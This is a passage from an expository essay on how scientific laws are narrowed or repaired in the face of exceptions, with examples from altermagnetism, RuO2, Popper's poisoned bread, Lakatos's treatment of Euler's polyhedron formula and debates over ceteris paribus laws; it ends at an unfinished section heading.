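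The difference lies in how the crystal's symmetry relates the atoms whose moments point up to those whose moments point down. In an ordinary antiferromagnet, we can carry one set onto the other by shifting the crystal or by inverting it through a point. The energies E of the two spins are then equal for every momentum k:

E↑(k) = E↓(k)

In an altermagnet, only a rotation or a reflection, sometimes combined with a shift, carries one set onto the other. If R is that operation, the condition is weaker:

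E↑(k) = E↓(Rk)

An up electron must have the same energy as a down electron moving in the rotated direction, but their energies may differ when they move in the same direction. In a simple example, the energy of up electrons includes a term Dkₓkᵧ and that of down electrons includes −Dkₓkᵧ, where D is a constant. A quarter turn changes the sign of kₓkᵧ, so it swaps the energies of the two spins, and the magnetisation stays at zero.

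Šmejkal, Sinova and Jungwirth (2022) say in *Emerging research landscape of altermagnetism* that the new class resolves the apparent contradiction that some materials behave like ferromagnets in certain experiments although their moments cancel. As with Curie's measurements, the division connects two things that investigators can check separately: the arrangement of moments in the crystal and the energies of its electrons.

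The evidence for altermagnetism is good in two materials that physicists had long classed as antiferromagnets, manganese telluride and chromium antimonide. *Two-Dimensional Magnetic Materials from Ferromagnetism to Altermagnetism* (2026), a review, lists both as benchmarks. Experimenters can measure electron energies by using light to knock electrons out of a crystal. Measurements on bulk chromium antimonide show an energy difference of 0.9 to 1.0 electronvolts between electrons of opposite spin, about forty times the typical thermal energy at room temperature. The review treats a third candidate, KV₂Se₂O, as less certain because later neutron measurements pointed to ordinary antiferromagnetism.

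Woodgate, Menai and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of altermagnetic order and smooth restoration of Kramers' spin degeneracy*, calculate that when chromium antimonide is heated, the energy difference blurs away well before the magnetic moments lose their order. In manganese telluride, it lasts nearly until the moments become disordered. The calculated ordering temperatures are 920 kelvin for chromium antimonide and 160 kelvin for manganese telluride, but the measured values are 705 and 306 kelvin, so the general trend is more trustworthy than the exact temperatures.

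### The dispute over ruthenium dioxide

Ruthenium dioxide was one of the first materials that theorists proposed as an altermagnet, but it may not be magnetically ordered. Early measurements suggested that it was an ordinary paramagnetic metal. Neutron experiments then seemed to show alternating magnetic moments of about 0.05 Bohr magnetons on the ruthenium atoms, and theorists predicted that electrons of opposite spin would differ in energy by more than one electronvolt.

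Mavani, He and Tsymbal (2026), in *Conditions for Altermagnetism in RuO2*, review the experiments that followed. Muons are unstable particles that act as tiny compass needles when they stop inside a crystal. Muon measurements showed that any steady magnetic moment in the bulk material must be below about 0.0005 Bohr magnetons, a hundredth of the earlier figure. A study that combined muons with neutrons attributed the original neutron signal to neutrons that had scattered more than once. If so, that signal was not evidence of magnetic order in the bulk crystal. *Absence of magnetic order and magnetic fluctuations in RuO2* (2025) also reports finding neither down to 3.3 kelvin.

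Thin films are harder to judge. In some films less than 4 nanometres thick, stretched or squeezed to fit the crystal beneath them, experimenters have found electrical signs of magnetism that weaken as the strain relaxes. But *Absence of magnetic order in epitaxial RuO2 revealed by X-ray linear dichroism* (2026) reports that the X-ray signal from its films hardly changed with temperature, whereas a signal from magnetic order should have changed. *Surface-Localized Magnetic Order in RuO2 Thin Films Revealed by Low-Energy Muon Probes* (2025) found static magnetic order only near the surface, where it was unevenly spread. Such a layer could produce a magnetic signal in one experiment and go undetected in another without making the whole film an altermagnet.

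Theorists disagree about what determines whether ruthenium dioxide is magnetic. Mavani and colleagues calculate that it is non-magnetic when unstrained and that the right strain can make it an altermagnet. In their calculations, missing ruthenium atoms do little to produce magnetic order and can weaken it. Liang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving the Magnetic Ground-State Controversy in RuO2*, find that the magnetic and non-magnetic states have almost the same energy, so defects can determine which one occurs. In their model, nearly perfect crystals would order only below 3 to 5 kelvin, and films with many defects would order at 300 to 400 kelvin. This would explain why different laboratories get different results. However, the model's average error is 14 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, which is large for comparing states so close in energy. *Altermagnetism from the viewpoint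 of chemistry* (2026) advises caution with any calculated magnetic order when the energy difference is this small.

Faraday had to purify his lead before he could classify it. Physicists now have a similar problem separating the effects of strain and missing atoms, which often occur together in a thin film. Testing a thick, unstrained crystal with many ruthenium atoms missing would help. It should order magnetically if Liang and colleagues are right about defects, but probably not if Mavani and colleagues are right about strain.

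## When narrowing a law improves it and when it empties it

Strain and missing atoms are both testable explanations of why only some ruthenium dioxide seems magnetic. Physicists could instead have written that ruthenium dioxide is non-magnetic except in the samples that are magnetic. No experiment could refute that statement, but nobody could learn anything from it.

### Five repairs

Suppose a law has the form "for all x, if Fx then Gx", and investigators find an object a that is F but not G. The table shows five ways to repair the law, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

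| Repair | New form | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the exceptions | ∀x ((Fx ∧ x ≠ a) → Gx) | The law for every other F | Any claim about a, or any reason why it differs |
| Add a condition C | ∀x ((Fx ∧ Cx) → Gx) | The law wherever C holds | Every F without C, including any that obey |
| Divide the class into F₁ and F₂ | ∀x (F₁x → Gx) ∧ ∀x (F₂x → Hx) | A law for every member of the class | A single law for the whole class |
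| Redescribe the case | ∀x (F′x → Gx), where a is not F′ | The wording of the law | The old meaning of a word, and some predictions with it |
| Replace the law with a wider one | ∀x (Kx → Lx), which implies G for the ordinary cases and not for a | The old successes, as consequences | The old law, and often its simplicity |

Chemists added the condition that a gas must be below its critical temperature for pressure to liquefy it. They could instead have listed the six gases that Faraday failed to liquefy as exceptions. Faraday divided magnetic substances into classes. Stokes redescribed a fluorescent body as a new source of light. The resonance formula for the refractive index is a wider law that covers both orders of colours.

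Listing exceptions, adding a condition and redescribing a case all put a further restriction in front of the arrow. The repaired law then follows from the original one and covers fewer cases, so logic alone does not separate a useful restriction from a useless one. In the extreme case, G itself serves as the condition:

∀x ((Fx ∧ Gx) → Gx)

"All bodies that expand when heated expand when heated" is true whatever experiments show. To keep a narrowed law from becoming empty in this way, we must be able to tell whether its condition is met without first finding out whether the law holds.

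A condition is worth more if it works in both directions:

∀x ((Fx ∧ ¬Cx) → ¬Gx)

This second statement adds information, because it does not follow from the original law and contradicts that law if any F lacks C. Chemists know both halves for liquefaction by pressure. Pressure can liquefy a gas below its critical temperature but not above it.

### Gore's two versions of the expansion law

Gore applied this choice to the law that all bodies expand when heated. We can either add exceptions ("except water at its freezing point", silver iodide at 300 °C, a fusible alloy (a mixture of metals with a low melting point) at a particular temperature, and so on) or, if we can, state the molecular condition that determines the result in every case. His figure for silver iodide looks like a slip, because the solid contracts sharply at about 147 °C, which is close to 300 °F.

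Gore did not know the molecular condition. Silver iodide, like water, loses an open arrangement of particles as it warms. This explains why both contract, but we can apply it to a third substance only if we already know how its particles are arranged.

Thermodynamics supplies an exact condition that does not mention molecules. Let V be a body's volume, T its absolute temperature, p the pressure on it and S its entropy, a measure of its disorder. Then:

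(∂V/∂T at constant p) = −(∂S/∂p at constant T)

A body therefore expands when heated if and only if squeezing it at constant temperature makes it more orderly. Squeezing water at 2 °C makes it less orderly, because the pressure breaks down the open arrangement of its molecules.

Sudden compression warms most substances, but this law implies that it should cool any substance that contracts on heating. Nobody could infer that from Gore's list. The change in temperature is αTΔp/(ρc), where α is the fractional expansion per degree, ρ the density and c the specific heat. Near 1 °C, α for water is about −0.00005, so 25 atmospheres should cool it by about 0.008 °C. James Joule measured about that much cooling in the late 1850s. The thermodynamic law still doesn't give the figure of 4 °C, which somebody has to measure or calculate from a theory of water.

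### Popper and the poisonous bread

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, and that the more a theory rules out, the more it tells us about the world. But people can protect almost any theory from a contrary observation by adding an assumption or doubting the instruments. Popper objected to ad hoc changes, which only rescue a theory from an awkward result. He required changes to be independently testable, meaning that the new version must have testable consequences that the old one lacked.

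Textbooks illustrate this with the law that bread nourishes. In a French village, people baked bread normally from normally grown wheat, but most people who ate it became seriously ill, and many died. Someone could narrow the law to "all bread nourishes, except that batch". Every test of this version is also a test of the old one, and the only difference is that the fatal loaves no longer count against the law. Someone could instead narrow it to "all bread nourishes, except bread from wheat contaminated by a certain fungus", and describe the fungus. Investigators could then look for the fungus in the village's wheat, grow it on clean wheat and test the resulting bread, or analyse the fungus for known poisons.

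The gain comes entirely from what this version implies about contaminated bread. "Bread without the fungus nourishes" follows from the original law, so by itself it only weakens the law, just as leaving out the batch does. The new claims are that the fungus makes bread poisonous and that the fatal batch contained it. An investigator who mentions the fungus but won't commit to either claim has only made the law sound more scientific.

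Either claim may be false. The example seems to come from Pont-Saint-Esprit, in southern France, where bread apparently poisoned more than 200 people in August 1951 and killed several. Doctors first blamed ergot, a fungus that grows on cereals. Others suspected a mercury fungicide or a bleaching agent, and the cause is still disputed. By Popper's standard, the ergot explanation was an acceptable repair to the law whether or not it was right.

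A repair may take a long time to test. If the earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones during the year, but nobody could see this when Copernicus published his theory in 1543. His supporters said that the stars were too far away. This sounded like an excuse, but it implied that a good enough instrument would reveal the shift. Astronomers detected it in 1838, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). By contrast, one of Galileo's opponents tried to keep the moon a perfect sphere by supposing that an invisible substance covered its mountains and filled its craters, and he admitted that nobody could detect it. Galileo agreed that the substance existed, but said it was piled on top of the mountains and made them even higher.

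The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that astronomers had been right to keep Copernicus's theory, and to keep Newton's after Mercury's orbit failed to match its predictions. He proposed judging a series of theories instead of a single change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called a series progressive if each new version predicts unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. A list of exceptions that gains an entry after every failure does not meet this standard.

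Popper's demand helps investigators choose which repairs to test but gives them no reason to rely on a repair that has passed. He agreed with Hume that nothing justifies enumerative induction, and denied that passing tests makes a theory more probable. A baker who wants to know whether tomorrow's clean flour will be safe needs the inference that Popper rejected. Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, concludes that Popper's project was bound to fail because science cannot do without induction.

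### Euler's formula and the picture frame

Lakatos studied exceptions most closely in mathematics, where it is easy to check whether a case breaks a rule. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, follows an imaginary class through the history of a formula that Euler noticed in 1750. The footnotes identify the mathematicians whose arguments the students repeat. If a solid with flat faces (a polyhedron) has V corners, E edges and F faces, then according to the formula:

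V − E + F = 2

For a cube this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher in the dialogue offers a proof based on one that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1811:

1. Imagine that the surface is thin rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. A cube now gives 8 − 12 + 5 = 1, and the task is to show that every such network gives 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change. A cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
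3. Remove the triangles one at a time, working in from the outside in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face. Neither changes the total.
4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Restoring the face from step 1 makes the total 2.

Now take a square picture frame whose front and back each have a diagonal joint at every corner. The front has 8 corners, 4 faces and 12 edges, of which 4 are on the outside, 4 on the inside and 4 along the joints. The back is the same. Around the outside, 4 faces and 4 edges connect the front to the back, and there are 4 more of each around the hole:

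V = 8 + 8 = 16

E = 12 + 12 + 4 + 4 = 32

F = 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16

V − E + F = 16 − 32 + 16 = 0

One student replies that the frame is not really a polyhedron, a form of redescription that Lakatos calls monster-barring. The French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières did the same in 1890. He argued that through any point, at least one plane must cut a true polyhedron in a single polygon, whereas every plane through a point in the frame's hole cuts the frame in two separate polygons. Another student sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would turn the formula into the empty law that uses G as its own condition.

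*A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) describes monsters as objects people did not have in mind when they proposed the conjecture. Objecting to a counterexample on this ground can be fair, since someone who says that bread nourishes does not mean a plaster loaf in a shop window. But Adrien-Marie Legendre had defined a polyhedron in his 1794 textbook as any solid bounded by flat faces, and a picture frame clearly fits that definition.

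*Proofs and Refutations (II)* discusses exception-barring, in which mathematicians accept the frame as a real exception and restrict the formula. A student first excludes polyhedra with cavities or tunnels, then also excludes pairs of solids joined at an edge or a corner. A cube with a smaller cube on top has none of these features, but it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The student quotes Newton's advice in Query 31 to state exceptions as they occur, but rejects it because it means always waiting for the next counterexample. He then restricts the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This is much safer but excludes too much, such as an L-shaped block, which is not convex but gives 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

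The teacher prefers lemma-incorporation. This method finds the lemma, an intermediate claim in the proof, that an exception breaks and makes it a condition of the theorem. The frame breaks step 1 because it will not stretch flat after a face is removed. The cube with a smaller cube on top passes step 1 but breaks step 2. The upper face of the large cube is a square ring around the small one, and a single diagonal across the ring does not divide it in two. The improved theorem covers any polyhedron that will stretch flat after a face is removed and whose faces each split in two when cut along a diagonal.

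This theorem includes the L-shaped block and gives a reason for leaving out the frame. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the search for solids that obey Euler's formula also identified a worthwhile class, those whose surface can be deformed into a sphere. But it doubts that Lakatos's method of proofs and refutations brings about such changes in mathematics.

Laws of nature have no proofs of this kind, but physicists can sometimes derive a law from a theory and do something similar. Einstein, for example, could tell from the premises of his argument for Stokes's rule where to expect exceptions.

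### A wider formula

The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier had already gone beyond restricting Euler's formula in a paper of 1812–13. If a solid has c cavities and t tunnels, and its ring-shaped faces have p inner borders between them, his formula is:

V − E + F = 2(c − t + 1) + p

| Solid | Direct count | c, t, p | Lhuilier's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical cavity | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 4 |
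| Picture frame with corner joints | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Picture frame cut from one board | 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| Cube with a smaller cube on top | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |

The frame cut from one board gives a total of 2, as Euler's formula requires, but only because two effects happen to cancel. The tunnel lowers the total by 2, while the ring-shaped front and back raise it by 1 each. Anyone who tested the formula on this frame alone would have counted it as a success and not noticed that tunnels change the total.

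Lhuilier's formula fails for the two joined tetrahedra. He and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, seem to have believed that his list of exceptions was complete. Johann Hessel found the tetrahedra twenty years later.

### Counting bits

A rough way to compare a list with a condition is to count the bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to state each one. Suppose that chemists have tested a law on 100 substances and found 3 exceptions. The number of possible sets of 3 is:

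(100 × 99 × 98)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 161,700

Identifying one of these sets takes log₂ 161,700, or about 17.3 bits. Suppose a condition picks out the same 3 substances and is one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conditions in the chemists' agreed vocabulary. They can state it in 10 bits, which saves about 7.3 bits.

The saving also measures how unlikely it is that such a condition would fit by luck. The 1,024 conditions can match at most 1,024 of the 161,700 sets, so if the exceptions were scattered at random, the chance that some condition in the vocabulary would fit them is at most about 1 in 158. The saving grows with more evidence. Listing 30 exceptions among 1,000 substances takes about 191 bits, but a condition that still fits takes only 10.

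The condition is also more useful than the list for predicting how a new substance will behave. Read literally, the list implies that every new substance will obey the law, although 3 of the first 100 did not. A chemist who knows the condition can predict which new substances will break the law and test those predictions by experiment.

Such counts depend on the vocabulary. Somebody could invent the word "blick" for "water, silver iodide or fusible alloy", much as Goodman invented "grue", and state Gore's exceptions in a single word. A fair count must include the definition of "blick", which repeats the list. Chemists with different vocabularies may also disagree by several bits about the length of an ordinary condition, which matters when the saving is 7 bits but hardly at all when it is 181.

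### When a list is the best available

Sometimes nobody can find a short condition that rules out a law's exceptions. Chemistry students learn a rule for the order in which electrons fill the shells of an atom, along with about twenty exceptions, beginning with chromium and copper. In these atoms, the competing arrangements have such similar energies that small effects decide between them. Physicists can calculate the result for each atom, but no simple condition picks out exactly the atoms that follow the rule, so a student who needs the correct arrangement for copper is better off with the list of exceptions.

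A list is also useful before anyone can explain it. A pharmacist who learns that three drugs are dangerous with a fourth should write down their names at once and leave the explanation until later. Replacing the names with a guess about the drugs' chemistry would be risky, because the guess might leave out one of the three.

Lists of exceptions can also guide research. Lhuilier got the idea of a solid with a cavity from a friend's mineral collection, where he saw crystals enclosed in translucent ones. He first listed cavities, tunnels and ring-shaped faces as exceptions, then made them terms in his formula. Lakatos's teacher likewise finds nothing wrong with restricting Euler's formula to convex polyhedra for a time. Mathematicians can prove it for these, notice that the proof never uses convexity, and then widen the theorem, so the restriction does harm only if they stop at the convex case.

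### Conditions chosen after seeing the data

Finding a condition that fits the exceptions is impressive only if there were few conditions to choose from. Twenty bits can encode 1,048,576 conditions, more than six for every possible set of 3 substances out of 100. A chemist who searches them for one that fits three exceptions has a good chance of finding it, even if the exceptions have nothing in common.

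Medical researchers face this problem when they look for patients whom a treatment does not help. ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks, reported in 1988 that aspirin reduced deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease over five weeks by 23 per cent. When the investigators divided the patients by star sign, aspirin seemed slightly harmful to those born under Gemini or Libra, and they published this result as a warning about such divisions.

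"Aspirin prevents deaths, except among people born under Gemini or Libra" would satisfy Popper's demand for independent testability, because anyone can check a patient's birthday beforehand and the exception makes a prediction about new patients. But there are 66 ways to choose two star signs out of twelve, and at least one pair could easily appear not to benefit from aspirin by chance. Background facts give a reason to doubt this exception, since doctors know of no way for a star sign to interfere with aspirin, whereas they do know how a fungus could poison bread.

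Deborah Mayo, in *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), takes up Popper's idea of severe testing. On her account, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Searching through star signs for an exception does not severely test whether one exists, because the search is likely to turn up an apparent exception whether or not there is a real one.

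New cases can provide a severe test. Suppose the chemists with 1,024 conditions choose one that fits their first 100 substances and then try it on another 100. If it also picks out exactly the 3 exceptions in the second set, the odds against luck are 161,700 to 1 instead of 158 to 1, because they chose the condition before seeing the new results.

A known result can still test a law if nobody could have adjusted the law to fit it. Asaph Hall fitted his change in Newton's law to Mercury's orbit, so only other orbits, such as the moon's, could test the change. Einstein also knew the figure for Mercury beforehand, but his theory had no quantity he could adjust to match it.

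## Laws that hold within a range or with other things equal

Einstein's theories showed that Newton's laws of motion and gravity are not exactly true, but engineers still use them to design bridges and aircraft because the error is far too small to matter at ordinary speeds. Scientists can state such limits in a closed restriction, which gives the range of each condition it mentions and how large the error may be within that range. An open restriction adds a phrase such as "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus* in Latin) without listing the other things. Economists and biologists use many open restrictions, and philosophers disagree about whether such a law makes any definite claim.

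### The pendulum and Newton's momentum

According to the textbook formula, a pendulum of length L takes a time T₀ to swing across and back, where g is the acceleration of a falling body:

T₀ = 2π√(L/g)

The width of the swing does not appear, and Galileo believed that it made no difference. But gravity pulls the bob back in proportion to sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical, and the formula comes from replacing sin θ with θ itself, measured in radians. A closer approximation is θ − θ³/6. If the bob swings out to an angle A on each side, the extra term weakens the pull by a factor of about 1 − A²/8. The frequency depends on the square root of the pull, so the true period is:

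T ≈ T₀(1 + A²/16)

Newton's momentum needs a similar correction. For a body of mass m and speed v, Newton's formula is mv. In special relativity, with c for the speed of light, the momentum is:

p = mv/√(1 − v²/c²) ≈ mv(1 + v²/2c²)

The table gives the errors calculated from the exact expressions.

| Simple formula | Condition | True value is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Period of a pendulum | Swing of 10° to each side | 0.19% |
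| Period of a pendulum | 30° | 1.7% |
| Period of a pendulum | 90° | 18% |
| Momentum | The earth's orbital speed, 30 km/s | 0.0000005% |
| Momentum | One-tenth of the speed of light | 0.5% |
| Momentum | Half the speed of light | 15% |

As with Boyle's law, the usable range depends on how much error someone can accept. With an error of up to 1 per cent, the range extends to swings of about 23° and to speeds of about 14 per cent of the speed of light. An error of 0.19 per cent hardly matters to a student timing a few swings by hand, but it would make a pendulum clock lose nearly three minutes a day.

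Physicists find the range of an earlier law by writing the later theory's prediction as the earlier law multiplied by a correction, and working out where the correction becomes too large to ignore. Nobody could have found the range of Newton's formula for momentum, mv, from his theory alone, because the speed of light plays no part in it. His evidence did not reveal the limit either. The comet of 1680, whose orbit he calculated, reached about 530 kilometres a second as it passed the sun, and even at that speed mv is only about two parts in a million too low. In 1901 Walter Kaufmann studied electrons from radium that moved at more than half the speed of light, and found them harder to deflect than Newton's mechanics predicted.

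### Does "mass" still mean the same thing?

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each argued in 1962 that such calculations do not really recover the earlier law. Kuhn's argument about Newton and Einstein runs roughly as follows:

1. A word such as "mass" gets its meaning from the theory that uses it.
2. In Newton's theory mass is always conserved, whereas in Einstein's it can be converted into energy.
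3. The word therefore means different things in the two theories.
4. So when physicists derive p ≈ mv from relativity, the result looks like Newton's law but is a different statement.

Feyerabend added that a later theory often contradicts the earlier one even where their predictions nearly agree. Galileo gave a falling body a constant acceleration, but in Newton's theory the acceleration increases as the body nears the earth, by about 0.03 per cent over a fall of one kilometre.

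Physicists can state the range of speeds in which the formula mv for momentum holds without settling what mass is. An electron of charge q that crosses a magnetic field B at right angles moves in a circle of radius p/(qB), where p is its momentum. At one-tenth of the speed of light, Newton's formula makes the radius 0.5 per cent too small, and followers of Newton or Einstein can check this with the same ruler. Kuhn accepted that both can measure mass in the same way at low speeds. His argument still counts against saying that Newton's whole theory holds within the range, because mass can turn into energy at low speeds too. Feyerabend's example shows why a restricted law should state a margin of error. Newton's theory contradicts the claim that a falling body's acceleration is constant, but not the claim that it is constant to within 0.03 per cent over a kilometre.

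### Limits that are not smooth

Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics, objects that some theories do not turn smoothly into the ones they replaced. As v/c shrinks, relativistic momentum gets steadily closer to mv. Compare the equation:

εx² + x − 1 = 0

When ε is zero, the only solution is x = 1. When ε is 0.01, there are two solutions, about 0.99 and −101. As ε shrinks towards zero, one solution approaches 1 and the other goes to minus infinity, so setting ε to zero in the equation doesn't reveal the second solution. Mathematicians call this a singular limit.

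Batterman's best-known example is the rainbow. If light travels in rays, the rays leaving a raindrop crowd together at about 42° from the point opposite the sun, and the calculated brightness there is infinite. In the wave theory the brightness is finite, but it grows without limit as the wavelength λ shortens, in proportion to 1/λ^(1/3). The ray theory's error in brightness at that angle is therefore infinite for every wavelength, however short.

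Physicists can still state a range in which the ray theory holds, but it has to mention the angle as well as the wavelength, λ. The ray theory fails in a strip around the rainbow angle whose width is proportional to λ^(2/3). On the bright side of the strip, the wave theory also predicts fine light and dark fringes, which get closer together as the wavelength shrinks but do not fade. There the ray theory is accurate only for the average brightness over several fringes. Batterman also holds that nobody can explain the fringes without rays. Gordon Belot replied that the mathematics of the wave theory is enough. Their dispute about explanation does not affect where the ray theory is accurate.

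### A law about islands

A closed restriction covers only the conditions it mentions. For example, a magnet under an iron bob can make the pendulum formula fail at any width of swing. Many laws outside physics can be disturbed in so many ways that scientists don't try to list them, and say instead that the law holds *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces the phrase's use in English to William Petty, who argued in 1662 that if miners could get two ounces of silver as easily as they once got one, corn would cost twice as much silver, other things being equal. In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall compared the phrase to a pound, an enclosure for stray animals, in which economists temporarily confine disturbing causes.

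A law from biology makes a good test of what such a phrase means. Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, discusses the area law of island biogeography, the study of how species spread over separate patches of habitat:

S = cAᶻ

In the species-area law, S = cA^z, A is an island's area and S is the number of species of some group, such as reptiles, once arrivals and extinctions balance. The constants c and z depend on the group of species and the group of islands. With a typical z of 0.3, an island with ten times the area has about twice as many species. Ecologists explain this by saying that more stray animals reach a large island and that its populations are larger, so they are less likely to die out by chance. But a small island can have more species than a large one if it is closer to the mainland or has more varied habitats.

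These exceptions lead to a dilemma that Lange stated in 1993:

1. Without a hedge, the area law is false, because some islands do not fit it.
2. Adding the known exceptions does not make it true, because there is no end to the things that could disturb the number of species on an island.
3. With the hedge "unless something interferes", the law seems to mean only that S = cAᶻ except where it does not.
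4. The law is therefore either false or trivial.

### Can anyone test an open law?

In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) argue that the second half of the dilemma is fatal. Suppose that, other things being equal, all Fs are Gs, and an investigator finds an F. It does not follow that this F is a G, or even that it probably is, since other things may not be equal. The investigator could assume that they are. If that assumption can be checked, it can replace the hedge, and the law is no longer open-ended. Otherwise, the test depends on an untestable assumption.

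This argument works better against some hedges than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes laws that require disturbing factors to be absent from laws that only require them to stay the same. Investigators can test the second kind with a randomised experiment, even without knowing what the other factors are. They divide a sample at random, change one factor in one half, and compare the two halves. Random division makes the halves alike in everything else, apart from chance differences. But the change may have side effects. For example, a new teaching method may succeed only because its novelty makes the teachers keener. And the experiment strongly supports the law only for the population sampled.

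Glymour, in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, also defends the testability of open laws, arguing that investigators can verify or refute at least some of them "in the limit". As evidence accumulates, their verdict would eventually settle on the right answer, although they might never know that it had. This is a weaker kind of test than Earman and colleagues have in mind, and it is little help to someone who needs an answer by a certain date.

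Sometimes a better vocabulary turns an open restriction into a closed one. Lange argued that nobody could fully state the law that a metal bar's expansion is proportional to its rise in temperature, because one would have to add that nobody is hammering on its end, that no rigid case surrounds it, and so on. Earman and colleagues reply that a physicist can rule out all these cases by specifying that no outside stress acts on the bar's surface. This is a good answer to Lange, but they go too far in saying that the law is then rigorously true. It must also be limited to a range of temperatures, since copper expands by about 16.5 millionths of its length per degree at room temperature but by only about 10 millionths per degree at −173 °C.

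### Hempel's provisos

Philosophers who think that all laws are open often cite Carl Hempel's 1988 work on "provisos". His example used Newton's theory to predict the motion of two bodies under gravity. The prediction requires that no other force acts on them, whether electric, magnetic, frictional or even angelic. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, point out that Hempel did not think this list had to remain open. In Newton's second law, force means the total force, so the proviso can be stated in full as "the total force on each body equals the gravitational pull of the other".

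Hempel's proviso restricts an application of the theory, not the theory itself. If a magnet disturbs an iron pendulum, the formula for its period gives the wrong answer, because physicists derive it by assuming that the only forces on the bob are its weight and the pull of the string. Newton's second law still holds, and physicists can use it to calculate the magnet's effect. Earman and colleagues conclude that fundamental physics needs no "other things equal" clauses. They treat Kepler's ellipses and the law of free fall as applications, derived from laws together with assumptions about a particular case.

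Earman and Roberts's conclusion is about the form of fundamental laws, not their truth. Einstein's equation for gravity contains no "other things equal" clause, but it may still turn out to be false somewhere. They say that physicists look for a new law when they find exceptions to a fundamental law and cannot state the conditions behind those exceptions.

Hempel's one-sentence proviso is harder to copy in ecology. The number of species on an island changes only when species arrive, form there or die out, so an ecologist could require that the rates of these events differ between two islands only because the islands differ in area. But nobody has an exact law for how area alone affects these rates, comparable to Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them.

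Earman and colleagues would not count the area law as a law. They treat "smoking causes cancer, other things being equal" as shorthand for detailed findings, such as how much more often smokers develop lung cancer and how the compounds in smoke affect cells in a laboratory. On this view, the area law is shorthand for species counts on particular islands, the values of z that fit them, and the known effects of distance and habitat. An advantage of this view is that researchers can check every item. But ecologists want the law mainly for islands that nobody has surveyed, and they cannot tell from a summary of past findings how far to extend them.

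### Capacities

Nancy Cartwright argues that even the laws of physics hold only with other things equal. One of her examples is the law of sines, which Newton and Herschel extended from one colour to another. It holds in materials such as glass that have the same optical properties in every direction, but crystals such as calcite split a ray in two, and one of the two rays generally does not follow the law. She asks why physicists use laws that hold only in ideal cases to explain what happens in other cases.

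Her answer is that laws describe capacities, which things keep even when something else prevents the usual effect. A magnet has a capacity to attract a steel paper clip whether or not the clip moves. This also helps with a difficulty Peter Lipton raises in *All Else Being Equal*, that many hedged laws seem to have no instances. Planets would move in ellipses if nothing disturbed them, but no planet moves in an exact ellipse. A law about capacities can still be true of every planet.

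On Cartwright's view, a large area gives an island a capacity to hold many species, and a short distance from the mainland gives it another. Earman and Roberts object that a capacity may be present without being strong enough to matter, so naming it doesn't explain what actually happens. Ecologists can answer this if they know how the capacities combine. In a simple version of the theory behind the area law, P is the number of species on the mainland, I is the rate at which new species reach an empty island, and E is the rate at which species would die out if all P were present. If arrivals fall and extinctions rise in proportion to the number of species already there, the two balance when:

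S = P × I/(I + E)

Suppose that P is 100. A large, distant island with I = 2 and E = 2 species a year ends up with 50 species. A small island near the coast, with I = 10 and E = 5, ends up with about 67. The small island loses species faster, but gains them faster still. The formula explains this result without referring to capacities.

Cartwright also thinks that capacities justify extending the result of an experiment to other cases. The Gravity Probe B satellite carried a particular kind of quartz sphere, yet physicists used it to test what relativity implies for anything that spins near the earth. Earman and colleagues reply that physicists can rely on background laws instead. They add that positing capacities does not solve the problem of induction because, as Hume pointed out, we would still have to know that similar objects always have the same hidden powers.

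### Explaining every exception

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed in 1995 that asserting a hedged law is like writing a cheque, because it is a promise to explain every exception by some factor for which there is independent evidence. The law is not trivial, since the promise might turn out to be impossible to keep. If a small island has more species than expected for its size, an ecologist can point to the nearby coast and confirm its effect by counting the animals that arrive. The requirement of independent evidence resembles the demand that a change to a law should not be ad hoc.

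Earman and Roberts show that Pietroski and Rey's condition is too easy to meet. It requires an explanation for every exception but does not require the first property in a law to be relevant to the second. "Other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity" meets the condition, because the molecular structure of a rubber ball explains why it does not conduct, and also explains other facts about the ball. "Other things being equal, islands of more magnetic rock have more species" would also meet it, since an ecologist could explain each exception by the island's area, distance or habitats.

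### Reliable enough for the purpose

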